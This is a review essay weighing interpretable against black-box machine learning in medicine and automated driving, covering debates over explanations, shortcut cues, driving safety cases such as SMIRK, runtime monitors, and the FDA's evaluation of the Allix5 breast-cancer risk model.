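Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions call for *interpretable* models, which people can follow directly, instead of black boxes explained afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Rudin also shows an image classifier whose attribution maps look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so the maps cannot explain why the classifier gave one answer over the other.

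Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, a belief that leads many developers to accept opaque ones. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person, yet a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Needing more facts also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

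This evidence is strong for tables of meaningful facts, but it carries over poorly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and argues that developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Salay and Czarnecki describe one such design, a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with fragments of its training photographs. A bird expert can inspect the fragments but also needs to know whether the network judges similarity as people do, because it might match two wings based on the lighting.

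Rudin's argument does not require human cues. A simple rule based on the slur in lead aVL would be interpretable even though no cardiologist had used it before.

The philosopher Alex John London took almost the opposite position in 2019. As Grote (2023) summarises it in *The Allure of Simplicity*, medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands why. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before they knew how it relieved pain. In London's view, causal explanations of such tools are often misleading, so doctors should judge a model as they judge other treatments, preferably by randomised trials. On the asthma example, he answers that the model correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who could do without that care.

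That defence of the model is fair, but someone still has to notice that the hospital is asking the wrong question. In the asthma case, people noticed because they could see which cue the model was using.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in July 2021, accept interpretable models but oppose requiring an explanation for every medical black box. They say such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. A legal requirement could also exclude accurate models that are too complicated to summarise. For riskier devices, they would put more weight on clinical trials that test how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

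They make an exception for rationing. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to choose who gets one, patients are owed clear reasons fixed in advance, even if that makes the model less accurate. Even a hidden cue that predicted kidney damage perfectly could be an unacceptable basis for allocating treatment.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) focuses on decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a highlighted kidney has to guess whether the model responded to the kidney's shape or to something else in that area. Ghassemi still thinks explanations can help people audit a system for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk. Later evidence supports the doubts about individual images. Harvard Medical School's *Research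 suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven mapping methods on chest X-rays, covering ten conditions. Disagreement with doctors doesn't prove that a map is wrong, though, because a faithful map of a model that relies on a shortcut should disagree with them.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that the program that produces an explanation may itself be opaque, so a doctor would need a further reason to trust the explanation. They propose *computational reliabilism*, the view that people may believe a model's results if a reliable process produced them. Four kinds of evidence can show reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

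People who believe a model's result can still disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine a model that reliably warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Knowing which cue the model used would not resolve their disagreement.

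### Replies from 2021 to 2025

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a reliable model can become unreliable. In their example, people who live near a toxic factory have a higher risk of severe cancer, so a model correctly treats their postcode as a warning sign when a scan is unclear. When the factory closes, the risk disappears, and the model begins to recommend unnecessary operations. Surgeons may not realise that a tumour they removed would never have caused harm, because the patient seems cured. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. Even a trial would help only if it took place after the factory closed. If doctors knew that the model used the postcode, they could suspect a problem as soon as the factory closed.

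The same example weakens the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way over time, whereas many models change as they receive new data. Grote points out that people often expect the results of a drug trial to hold in other hospitals, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs from a clinic in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

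Grote also finds computational reliabilism too vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable system partly by comparison with an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a very bad model could qualify. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that their list of evidence is open to additions and that doctors must at least be able to judge whether a model's output is reasonable. That requirement is sensible for familiar cues but hard to meet for new ones, because a doctor who sees nothing wrong with an ECG cannot easily tell whether a model that flags it has found a new cue or made a mistake.

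*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations most directly, arguing that a hospital can have both explanations and testing. It also argues that the objection about the highlighted kidney applies less to health records than to images. If an explanation names a patient's blood sugar and body mass index, a doctor knows what those mean and can judge whether they make sense. Trials on patients are slow and expensive, so researchers could first use explanations to discard implausible models.

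Such screening would have caught the asthma problem, but if applied strictly, it would also discard every cue that medicine has not yet explained. Grote notes that an attribution map cannot show whether an unfamiliar region contains an artefact or a pattern people had missed. An implausible cue is a good reason to run another test before deciding whether to reject the model.

According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, few prospective studies have measured whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations can raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Véliz and colleagues warn that people already tend to trust automated advice too much, so more trust is not necessarily an improvement.

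The available comparison also does not settle whether explanations reduce accuracy. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 18.8% of studies used some form of explanation. Those studies had slightly better scores for outlining tumours (0.916 against 0.891), but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of them added a map to a finished model, which does not change the model's accuracy. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about Rudin's proposal to use a different kind of model.

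A useful trial would have to measure the errors that remain after doctors act on a model's output, because accuracy alone cannot show which of two models is safer. Suppose that an opaque model is wrong for 8 patients in 100 and that doctors always follow it. An interpretable model is wrong for 10, but doctors who can see its reasoning correct 4 of those errors. If they also wrongly overrule it once, the total is 7 errors and the interpretable model is better for patients. If they wrongly overrule it three times, the total is 9 and the opaque model is better.

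The evidence most clearly supports using explanations during development and auditing, when experts have time to test a suspicion with an experiment, as they did in the skin-lesion audit. A doctor looking at a single patient's explanation map cannot run such an experiment.

### A person walking a bicycle

Salay and Czarnecki propose a driving system modelled on human thinking. A fast neural network classifies each object by its appearance. If the network is unsure and there is time, a slower program reasons about what the object is. Reasoning helps because a cyclist is anyone who rides and propels a cycle, however odd the cycle looks. Flowers tied to the frame might confuse the fast network, but the slower program could identify them and work out that the rider is still a cyclist.

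Salay and Czarnecki's main example is a person walking beside a bicycle. The fast network gives probabilities of 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. A system that kept only the most likely answer would wrongly treat the person as a cyclist. Their method instead passes on a *credible set*, the smallest group of answers whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. At 95%, the set contains cyclist and pedestrian, so the vehicle should choose an action that is safe for both.

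The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, which a distribution shift can reduce, as it did in the scanner mark example. A 95% level also leaves the true answer out of the set up to 5% of the time. Raising the level to 99% would add "car" to the set, and there may be no single action that is safe for all three possibilities.

Reasoning is too slow when somebody suddenly appears in front of the car. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that the system should then assume the more vulnerable possibility and treat an unclear figure as a pedestrian. They admit they cannot show that people do this. Most research on hurried decisions involves gambling, where time pressure can make people take more risks. No experiment has tested the safety benefits of their proposed architecture.

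Hawke and colleagues use the same person and bicycle to argue for a driving system that learns from data. They think perception software can already detect almost anything engineers ask for, but that the categories engineers choose may discard information the car needs. A network that goes from sensor data to a planned movement can learn from recordings how drivers behave around people with bicycles, without having to decide whether the person is a cyclist or a pedestrian.

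This objection is strongest against a system that passes on a single label. A credible set preserves some of the uncertainty that is lost with a single label, but it still cannot represent anything outside the engineers' list. The learned driver is not limited to that list, but when it makes a mistake, there may be no wrong label for its developers to find.

Despite this contrast, the two proposals overlap on safety. Hawke and colleagues want a learned driver to recognise when it is uncertain and hand control to a simpler system that can stop the car. They also want separate, interpretable checks for specific dangers. The experiments with NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 support using such checks, since an outside constraint prevented most of its simulated collisions.

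Wayve has kept to learned driving while adding ways to check it. In 2024 it presented LINGO-2, a model that drives and comments in words on what it is doing. Such comments could help engineers find faults, but they may not match how a model drives. Alpamayo's written reasoning, for example, often called for a stop that the model did not plan. In 2025 Nissan announced a driver-assistance system that would combine Wayve's software with lidar, which measures distance without relying on learned camera cues.

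### Conditions for accepting a new cue

The following six conditions are this reference's own synthesis of these arguments and the evidence from driving and medicine. They do not come from a published standard.

- *Stability.* The cue predicts the answer throughout the stated conditions of use, including cases that separate it from likely confounders. Someone also watches for changes, such as the closure of the factory.
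- *Plausible mechanism.* Someone can explain why the cue works well enough to say where it should fail. If nobody can, the system should use the cue only under conditions that researchers have tested directly.
- *Outcome evidence.* Researchers have compared the cue with what happened to patients or road users, and not just with human labels. If the cue will change treatment, they also need to test the effect of acting on it.
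- *Resistance to manipulation.* People who could gain from changing the cue cannot easily do so, or the system remains safe when they do.
- *Time for human review.* A person can examine a doubtful case before anyone acts. If there is no time, the evidence must be good enough for the system to act alone.
- *Cost of error.* The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss determine how much evidence the other conditions require.

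These conditions also apply to human cues. A familiar cue has an advantage because people usually know some of the ways it fails, but heart width on a bedside film would not pass the stability test without a rule for discounting it.

The table applies the conditions to the slur found in the sudden cardiac death study and to the faint laser reflections from a pedestrian's feet. Each cue has a specific, limited use.

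| Condition | Slur in lead aVL, to help choose patients for an ultrasound | Reflections from under a bus, to slow the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Needs tests by other groups, which stored ECGs make possible | Unknown across vehicles, road surfaces and weather |
| Mechanism | Possibly scarring in the heart muscle | Clear: light passes under the bus and bounces off the feet |
| Outcome evidence | Weak prediction alone; no trial of acting on it | One anecdote, with no count of false detections |
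| Manipulation | Little reason for anyone to fake it | Easy to imitate with an object, but the car would only slow down |
| Time for review | Usually days | Almost none |
| Cost of error | An unnecessary scan, or false reassurance | A needless delay, or a rear-end collision if the car brakes hard |

The slur is not ready for routine use. If other hospitals confirm it, a doctor could reasonably count it as one reason among several to order an ultrasound. Using it to choose who receives an implanted defibrillator would require a trial, because surgery can cause serious harm.

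The reflections have a better mechanism but almost no published outcome evidence. Engineers could collect some by searching recorded drives for similar reflections and counting how often a person then appeared. Suppose 1 in 1,000 stopped buses has someone hidden behind it, and the reflections appear at 90% of those buses and 1% of the others. Only about 1 in 12 warnings would then involve a person. That may be enough to justify easing off the accelerator, but not an emergency stop in traffic.

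A system should also need much stronger evidence before a new cue can make it less cautious. Reflections from under a bus can justify slowing down, but their absence does not show that the road is clear, since a wheel or a low side panel could block the laser. Likewise, a normal wave in lead aVL should not be a reason to cancel an ultrasound that a doctor would otherwise order.

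## How do safety cases for automated driving deal with cues?

A developer who wants a car to rely on a learned cue has to defend that choice in a safety case. In most published methods for writing one, developers assess how often the network makes errors, under what conditions and with what consequences, but not which cues it uses. They also add sensors and monitors in case the network is wrong. This works well for random errors, but a network that relies on a wrong cue repeats the same error, which is much harder to allow for.

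### From a crash to a test score

A driving safety case contains claims about the vehicle, such as how often it may crash, and claims about its parts, such as how often a network recognises a traffic light. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that earlier safety cases rarely showed how one kind of claim supports the other. They worked through an example with a network that detects objects in lidar data:

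1. *The hazard.* The car approaches a stopped car and has to brake. If it stops braking for too long, it crashes.
2. *The errors that cause it.* In the worst case, a break in braking of 0.48 seconds is enough, which is five frames at ten frames a second. The tracking software remembers a car until the network has missed it nine times in a row. It therefore takes at least 14 missed frames to cause a crash.
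3. *The conditions that make errors likelier.* The researchers expected more misses in crowded scenes, with over ten objects within 40 metres, so they treated these separately.
4. *The test.* They counted how often the network missed the car directly ahead and ignored all its other mistakes, which do not contribute to this hazard.

The longest approach to a stopped car, which starts at the top speed of 40 km/h, lasts 55 frames. If the network misses the car in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, the chance of at least 14 misses is

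$$P(\text{14 or more}) = \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the network missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses, at the upper limit | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Although the network missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, these scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk because 67 frames are too few to rule out a high miss rate. A developer could reduce the calculated risk just by collecting more frames of crowded scenes.

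Weighting the two columns by how common such scenes are gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that every such sequence ends in a crash, and that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. Their final limit is a probability of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame, which would allow a crash about every 5,000 kilometres. The example illustrates the method and does not show that this network is safe enough.

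### Why a wrong cue breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that each miss is independent of the last. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, because a network that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

Suppose the network relies on a cue that 1 in 1,000 stopped cars lacks, and it never detects those cars. Its miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. The 1,479 ordinary test frames would contain one or two of these misses, along with about 77 others. But the chance of a crash on each approach would be about 11 times as high, rising from about 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000.

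Salay and colleagues suggest using separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. That requires knowing which cars are unusual *for the network*, and those may look ordinary to a person. The tests that hide or swap part of an image could help, since they can show which cars lack the cue.

### The chain of causes in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. In its causal model, a *triggering condition* activates a *functional insufficiency*, which is a weakness in some part of the system. That part then produces a wrong output, called an *output insufficiency*, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

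In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch add a step to the start of the chain. They call the source of a neural network's functional insufficiency a *safety concern*. The distance-estimating network that needed a shadow to detect an obstacle fits this chain well.

| Step | The shadow example |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | Nearly every car in the training recordings has a dark shadow beneath it |
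| Functional insufficiency | The network relies on the shadow to detect obstacles |
| Triggering condition | An obstacle without a visible shadow lies on the road |
| Output insufficiency | The network reports an empty road |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |

The last step does not always follow. For example, lidar might detect the obstacle. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, the network mistakes an unfamiliar road sign that means "stop" for a different sign that also means "stop", and the car still behaves safely.

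They argue that engineers should start with the concern rather than the wrong output, because the same wrong output can have several causes that need different remedies. For example, a network may miss an obstacle because of fog or because of a missing shadow. More training pictures of fog would not help when the cause is a missing shadow.

It is less clear whether the standard covers deliberate tampering. Abrecht and colleagues use a stop sign with an adversarial patch as an example of a triggering condition. But Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), who worked from a draft of the standard, say in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that it explicitly excludes attacks. A developer whose network relies on easily altered cues would be wise to cover tampering in the safety case, whichever standard it falls under.

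### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen concerns in four groups.

| Source of the concern | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can fully specify the operational design domain; the data do not cover all of it; it changes over time |
| The data | Training data leak into the tests; labels are poor; the data are biased; the data come from a different setting or sensor |
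| The network | Choices made in training have side effects; the network's uncertainty is hard to measure; it is brittle; people cannot understand it |
| The evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation do not match; the scores ignore safety; nobody knows how the network handles rare cases |

Shortcuts do not have an entry of their own, but four of the concerns should lead an engineer to look for them.

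An engineer can check for *data bias* before training a model, by looking for suspicious links between cues and labels. Adding examples of a rare group to correct a bias can introduce new ones, so the engineer has to repeat the check after each correction.

*Brittleness* means that a change that should not matter alters the output. Abrecht and colleagues cite a network that detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, apparently because it had learned to associate guitars with people. Brittleness can also appear as an object that is detected in one video frame and missed in the next. Engineers can look for this flickering without having a particular cue in mind.

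*Incomprehensibility* limits what a safety case can show. If nobody knows how a network reaches its output, the evidence consists mostly of statistics from tests, and these can miss a wrong cue that rarely causes errors in the test data.

*Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation* comes closest of the four to defining a shortcut. Developers intend the network to detect pedestrians, but they give it a set of labelled pictures, and several rules may fit those pictures equally well. Abrecht and colleagues connect this to underspecification.

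The list tells engineers where to look but not how. The authors left out remedies on purpose, because these depend on the particular system.

### Do the standards require human-interpretable cues?

None of the three main documents on learned components and autonomous vehicles requires a network to use cues that people can interpret.

The most detailed method is AMLAS, which is free and comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from setting the scope of the safety case to deploying the model. Developers must always set requirements for performance and for robustness, meaning that the model still works when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Interpretability is a "soft constraint" that becomes a safety requirement only if the developer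 can link it to a safety outcome.

That link is easy to make in some systems. A doctor who is supposed to catch a model's mistakes, for example, has to understand its output. But a car that brakes within half a second has no such supervisor, so its developer could follow AMLAS in full without finding out which cues the network uses.

AMLAS restricts cues indirectly, through its requirements for data. In one of its examples, the training images for a model used on X-rays in British hospitals must represent the types of machine used there. This is meant to keep the model from learning the quirks of other machines, but it would not stop the model from learning that one of the hospitals' own machines is used for sicker patients. AMLAS also requires a test dataset that the developers never see, and the people who collect it should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They could include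 cases in which a suspected cue points to the wrong answer.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for a vehicle or other product that operates without human supervision. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning, but does not prescribe a technology. It calls for independent assessment, and for developers to choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, if a claim in the safety case was wrong.

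ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage the data throughout its life, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking the component after release. Explainability is one of several properties that can support the argument, and the developer decides how much of it the system needs.

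This flexibility seems reasonable, because human-interpretable cues can fail and obscure ones can be reliable. But it means that an outsider cannot tell from compliance with these documents whether anyone has looked for shortcuts.

### SMIRK, a public safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, but Borg and colleagues released SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built for a driving simulator, with all of its safety evidence. They followed AMLAS and limited the system's use to a rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

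SMIRK brakes only if an object passes several checks. The radar must detect an object that the car will hit within four seconds, and a neural network must then find a pedestrian in the camera image. Next, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data. This detector is a second network, which compresses the image to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the system treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. Finally, simple rules reject physically absurd detections, such as a flying pedestrian.

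The pedestrian network was trained on three simulated people. About 98% of its training images contained a person, and the only other object was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of them. Any object standing out against the green fields was therefore an excellent cue for a pedestrian. The network misidentified cones and spheres as people in the first round of tests, and pyramids in the second. These errors are consistent with the network using this cue, but they do not prove it. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data are particularly limited as a source of examples without pedestrians.

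The anomaly detector solved this problem but created another. The table shows results from the second round, which used three people and two shapes that were new to the networks.

| | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m, per image | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, per image | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |

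The system rejected every cone, sphere, cube and pyramid, but it missed nearly 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. Both figures are within the limits, so Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets its requirements. They considered the child the hardest case, so they looked at it most closely, and found that the system met the limits for the child too.

Their figures suggest a different problem, which concerns one of the three people, a male construction worker. The other two were a woman in business clothes and a child. Subtracting the misses for those two leaves about 2,590 for the construction worker, or about 8.4% of the images of him within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The system still passes because the limit applies to the average over all pedestrians. But it must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and road workers are among the people most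 likely to be standing on a rural road.

The anomaly detector probably rejected the construction worker because he looked unlike the three people in the training data. Nobody had checked which cues its learned measure of familiarity depends on. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object in every later frame, so a single mistaken rejection could prevent braking altogether. In the simulated drives, however, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker. It collided in only two, where the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres away.

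Ignoring unfamiliar objects makes some sense for a system that assists a driver. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but nobody can undo needless sudden braking. A driverless car has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

The published results are enough to write a short safety argument about one cue. The wording here is illustrative and does not come from SMIRK's own safety case.

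- *Claim:* In the stated conditions, SMIRK does not brake for an object merely because the object stands out against the fields.
- *Argument:* The pedestrian network sometimes accepts such objects, so the claim rests on the anomaly detector, which has to reject any that get through.
- *Evidence:* The anomaly detector rejected every simple shape in both rounds of tests. SMIRK also did not brake in any of the 13 simulated drives towards such a shape, or when the researchers repeated them with slightly different speeds and distances.
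- *Objection:* Four plain shapes in a simulator say little about real traffic cones, signs or animals. The component that supports the claim also rejects some real people.

The objection is the most useful line. The developer can use it to decide which tests to run next, and it shows that anyone who accepts the claim also accepts more missed construction workers.

### Can a car tolerate a cue that nobody knows about?

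A developer cannot find every wrong cue before release, so the car needs other protection, such as a second sensor. Abrecht and colleagues list combining sensors as a remedy for brittleness, and AMLAS allows weaker requirements for a learned component if a conventional one backs it up. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together and how the car combines their outputs. SMIRK has radar and a camera, but it brakes only when both detect something. This reduces needless braking but not missed pedestrians, because the car doesn't brake if either sensor misses the pedestrian.

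A system can also use earlier detections to make up for missed ones. AMLAS gives the example of a system that ignores a brief failure to detect a pedestrian, since people do not vanish. The tracking software in the lidar example did the same for stopped cars. This protects against random misses, but not against a car or person that the network never detects.

*Runtime monitors* check a network while the car is driving. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) suggests recording how often a car meets inputs unlike its training data, as a measure of how well development matched the real world. An anomaly detector like SMIRK's can do this, but it is poorly suited to catching shortcuts, because a network can follow a wrong cue in a scene that resembles its training data.

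Other monitors learn to predict when a network will fail. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built one whose rules people can read. It groups driving conditions by weather, place, time of day and image quality, and marks the groups in which a camera-based detector tends to miss objects. They compared it with four alternatives, including one that raised alarms at random. The table shows how well three of them handled misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car.

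| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught, share of images | Hazardous misses remaining, share of images | Needless alarms, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising an alarm almost all the time. The readable monitor rarely interrupted the car and caught none of them. Salvi and colleagues argue that it had little left to catch because they had already excluded the worst conditions. But more hazardous misses remained with the readable monitor than with the random one. The test images contained only about ten such misses, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the readable monitor makes the car safer.

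The readable rules did help the researchers write down conditions in which the car should not use the detector, such as clear nights on city streets when the image is very dark. A person can check that rule and see why it might be true. Another rule excludes certain overcast days on city streets, but the reason is much less obvious. This rule could reflect a real weakness of the detector or an accident of the data.

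ISO 21448 requires *field monitoring* after release, in which developers check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was correct and look for new risks as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many older datasets. A network trained on those datasets would probably classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian and might predict that the rider will move at walking speed.

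Monitoring reveals a wrong cue sooner when the cue fails more often. In the example of the lidar network, a car travelling at 40 km/h meets 80 stopped cars an hour. If 1 in 1,000 were invisible to the network, a test car with a human ready to brake would meet one about every 12 hours. If 1 in 10 million were invisible, it would meet one about every 125,000 hours. Developers can therefore expect to find the common failures in supervised testing, but may learn of the rarest ones only from a large fleet, possibly after a crash.

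### What regulators and developers ask for

European regulators mostly assess how the vehicle behaves and how the manufacturer manages safety, and let the manufacturer choose the cues. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving. That regulation is based on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer, tests and monitoring in service.

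The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, require manufacturers to document their safety concept for the authorities and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. The EU's AI Act does not apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to these vehicles, and leaves the matter to vehicle law. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard with cues that no human driver uses. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

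In their public accounts, developers emphasize checking a network's decisions more than explaining the cues it uses. Aurora, which completed the safety case for its driverless trucks in 2025 before launching them in Texas, combines learned models with fixed rules that the truck must obey. Waymo said in December 2025 that a separate software layer in its cars checks the path that the learned driving model proposes.

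Such checks can catch a bad decision about something the car has detected, as the outside constraint did when NVIDIA's model failed to brake for obstacles. They protect less well against a wrong cue in perception. If the checking software relies on the same perception network, and that network has missed a pedestrian, a path through the pedestrian will pass the check.

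## How do medical device regulators deal with cues?

Medical regulators, like vehicle regulators, mostly judge a learned model by its performance and let the manufacturer choose the cues. A recent American decision shows how this works for a product whose maker says it relies on cues people cannot see.

### The order for Allix5

Allix5, which Clairity sells as Clairity Breast, uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Clairity's founder, the Harvard professor Connie Lehman, told Diagnostic Imaging that AI can find clues in mammograms that are "invisible to the human eye".

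The FDA's 2025 order let Clairity market the software through the *De Novo* route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. The order also creates a category for such software and sets conditions, called *special controls*, that later products of the same type must meet too:

- *Test data.* The manufacturer must test the device on data independent of the training data. The data must represent the intended patients and the range of sources and image quality likely in use.
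- *Discrimination and calibration.* The device must rank patients well by risk, which the AUC measures, and its predicted risks must match the observed ones across the whole range.
- *Subgroups.* The manufacturer must report both measures by study site, demographic group, imaging system and "any other applicable confounders of clinical interest".
- *Reproducibility.* The score must stay consistent across equipment, settings and positions of the patient.
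- *Software.* The manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its inputs and outputs, and show that the software checks whether an image is good enough to use.
- *Labelling.* Users must be told about the test results, the compatible equipment and the groups for whom the device may not work.
- *Monitoring.* After release, the manufacturer must look for changes in performance, investigate their causes and tell users how well the device currently performs.

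Several of these conditions could reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, even if no one identifies the shortcut. For instance, a model that relied on the type of scanner might do worse on one imaging system than on another. But the order doesn't require Clairity to name the features that predict cancer, and a technical description could cover every layer of the network without mentioning any cues.

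### What the clinical evidence shows

The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision in *Allix5*. According to the summary, Clairity trained the model on mammograms from 22 sites and tested it on 77,511 past exams from 44,112 patients at five other sites. For 1,723 of these exams, a biopsy confirmed cancer within five years.

The AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.72. The FDA required the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.64, a threshold based on published results for traditional risk models, which use facts such as age and family history. Some of the women already had cancer at the time of the exam, so the FDA also looked at the results without the cancers diagnosed within 90 days of a suspicious reading.

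| | All exams | Without current cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 77,511 | 77,072 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Lowest-risk tenth, predicted and observed risk | 0.91%, 0.67% | 0.91%, 0.64% |
| Highest-risk tenth, predicted and observed risk | 9.05%, 9.19% | 8.65%, 5.73% |

Excluding just 439 exams lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.66. The model must therefore have ranked existing cancers much better than future ones, so part of the original result comes from tumours that radiologists had already noticed. Some of the remaining performance may come from tumours that radiologists missed, since those count as future cancers. Still, the model separated risk usefully, with observed risk about nine times as high in the highest tenth as in the lowest.

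The existing cancers also hid a calibration problem. Without them, the model overestimated risk in the highest tenth by about half. The FDA's test of calibration adds up the errors in all ten groups:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{(p_i - o_i)^2}{\operatorname{var}(o_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the average predicted risk in group $i$, $o_i$ is the observed risk, and the variance measures how uncertain $o_i$ is. $G$ was about 95, and the published error margins imply that the highest tenth alone contributed more than 80 of it. The device still passed, because the test asks whether the errors stay within preset limits on average. The women with the highest scores are the ones the device most needs to get right, so an average over all ten groups is a weak check.

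The FDA argues that guidelines already recommend extra screening or prevention at a five-year risk of 1.7% or 3%, so a woman whose true risk is 5.73% would qualify anyway. This is reasonable for screening, but less reassuring for a woman deciding whether to take a preventive drug with side effects, because the size of her risk matters to that choice. The label warns users to interpret scores above 5% with caution.

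Results also varied between groups of patients. The study included only 21 cancers among exams of women with breast implants, too few to show that the device works for them. It also did not show acceptable calibration for Asian women, women under 50 or women 65 and over, and the two age groups account for 54% of the exams. The FDA lists small samples, repeated statistical testing and a real lack of effectiveness as possible reasons. The AUC was 0.67 for Black women and 0.73 for white women. The FDA considers the score's benefits and risks greatest in women without a current cancer, and for Black women in that group the AUC was 0.63, slightly below the goal of 0.64.

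### What the results reveal about the cues

Allix5 must do more than sort women by whether they have dense breasts, because its AUC was 0.69 among women with dense breasts and 0.71 among the others. A model could do fairly well by measuring density alone, since dense tissue raises the risk of cancer, and radiologists can see it. Allix5 also does more than estimate age in broad bands, because its AUC was 0.68 or 0.69 within each of three age groups. Finer differences in density or age could still contribute.

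The hospital is also an unlikely explanation, because cancer rates at the five test sites ranged only from 1.7% to 2.5%. Ranking the exams by site alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.861 in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The device could still rely on a shortcut within a site, for example if staff use a particular machine for women with a family history of cancer. The FDA's summary lists site among the planned subgroup analyses, but its results tables have no rows for the five sites, so outsiders cannot check whether the device did badly at one of them.

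Clairity tested reproducibility in two ways. In the first test, it measured how mammograms of the same women varied between visits, then simulated that variation in images from 102 other patients. Differences between patients accounted for 98% of the variation in scores. However, the average coefficient of variation, the spread of repeated scores relative to their average, was 17.5%. A score of 3% would typically shift by about half a percentage point, enough to move some women across a guideline threshold. In the second test, Clairity replaced an image with another valid image of the same view. Agreement was lower but within the accepted limit.

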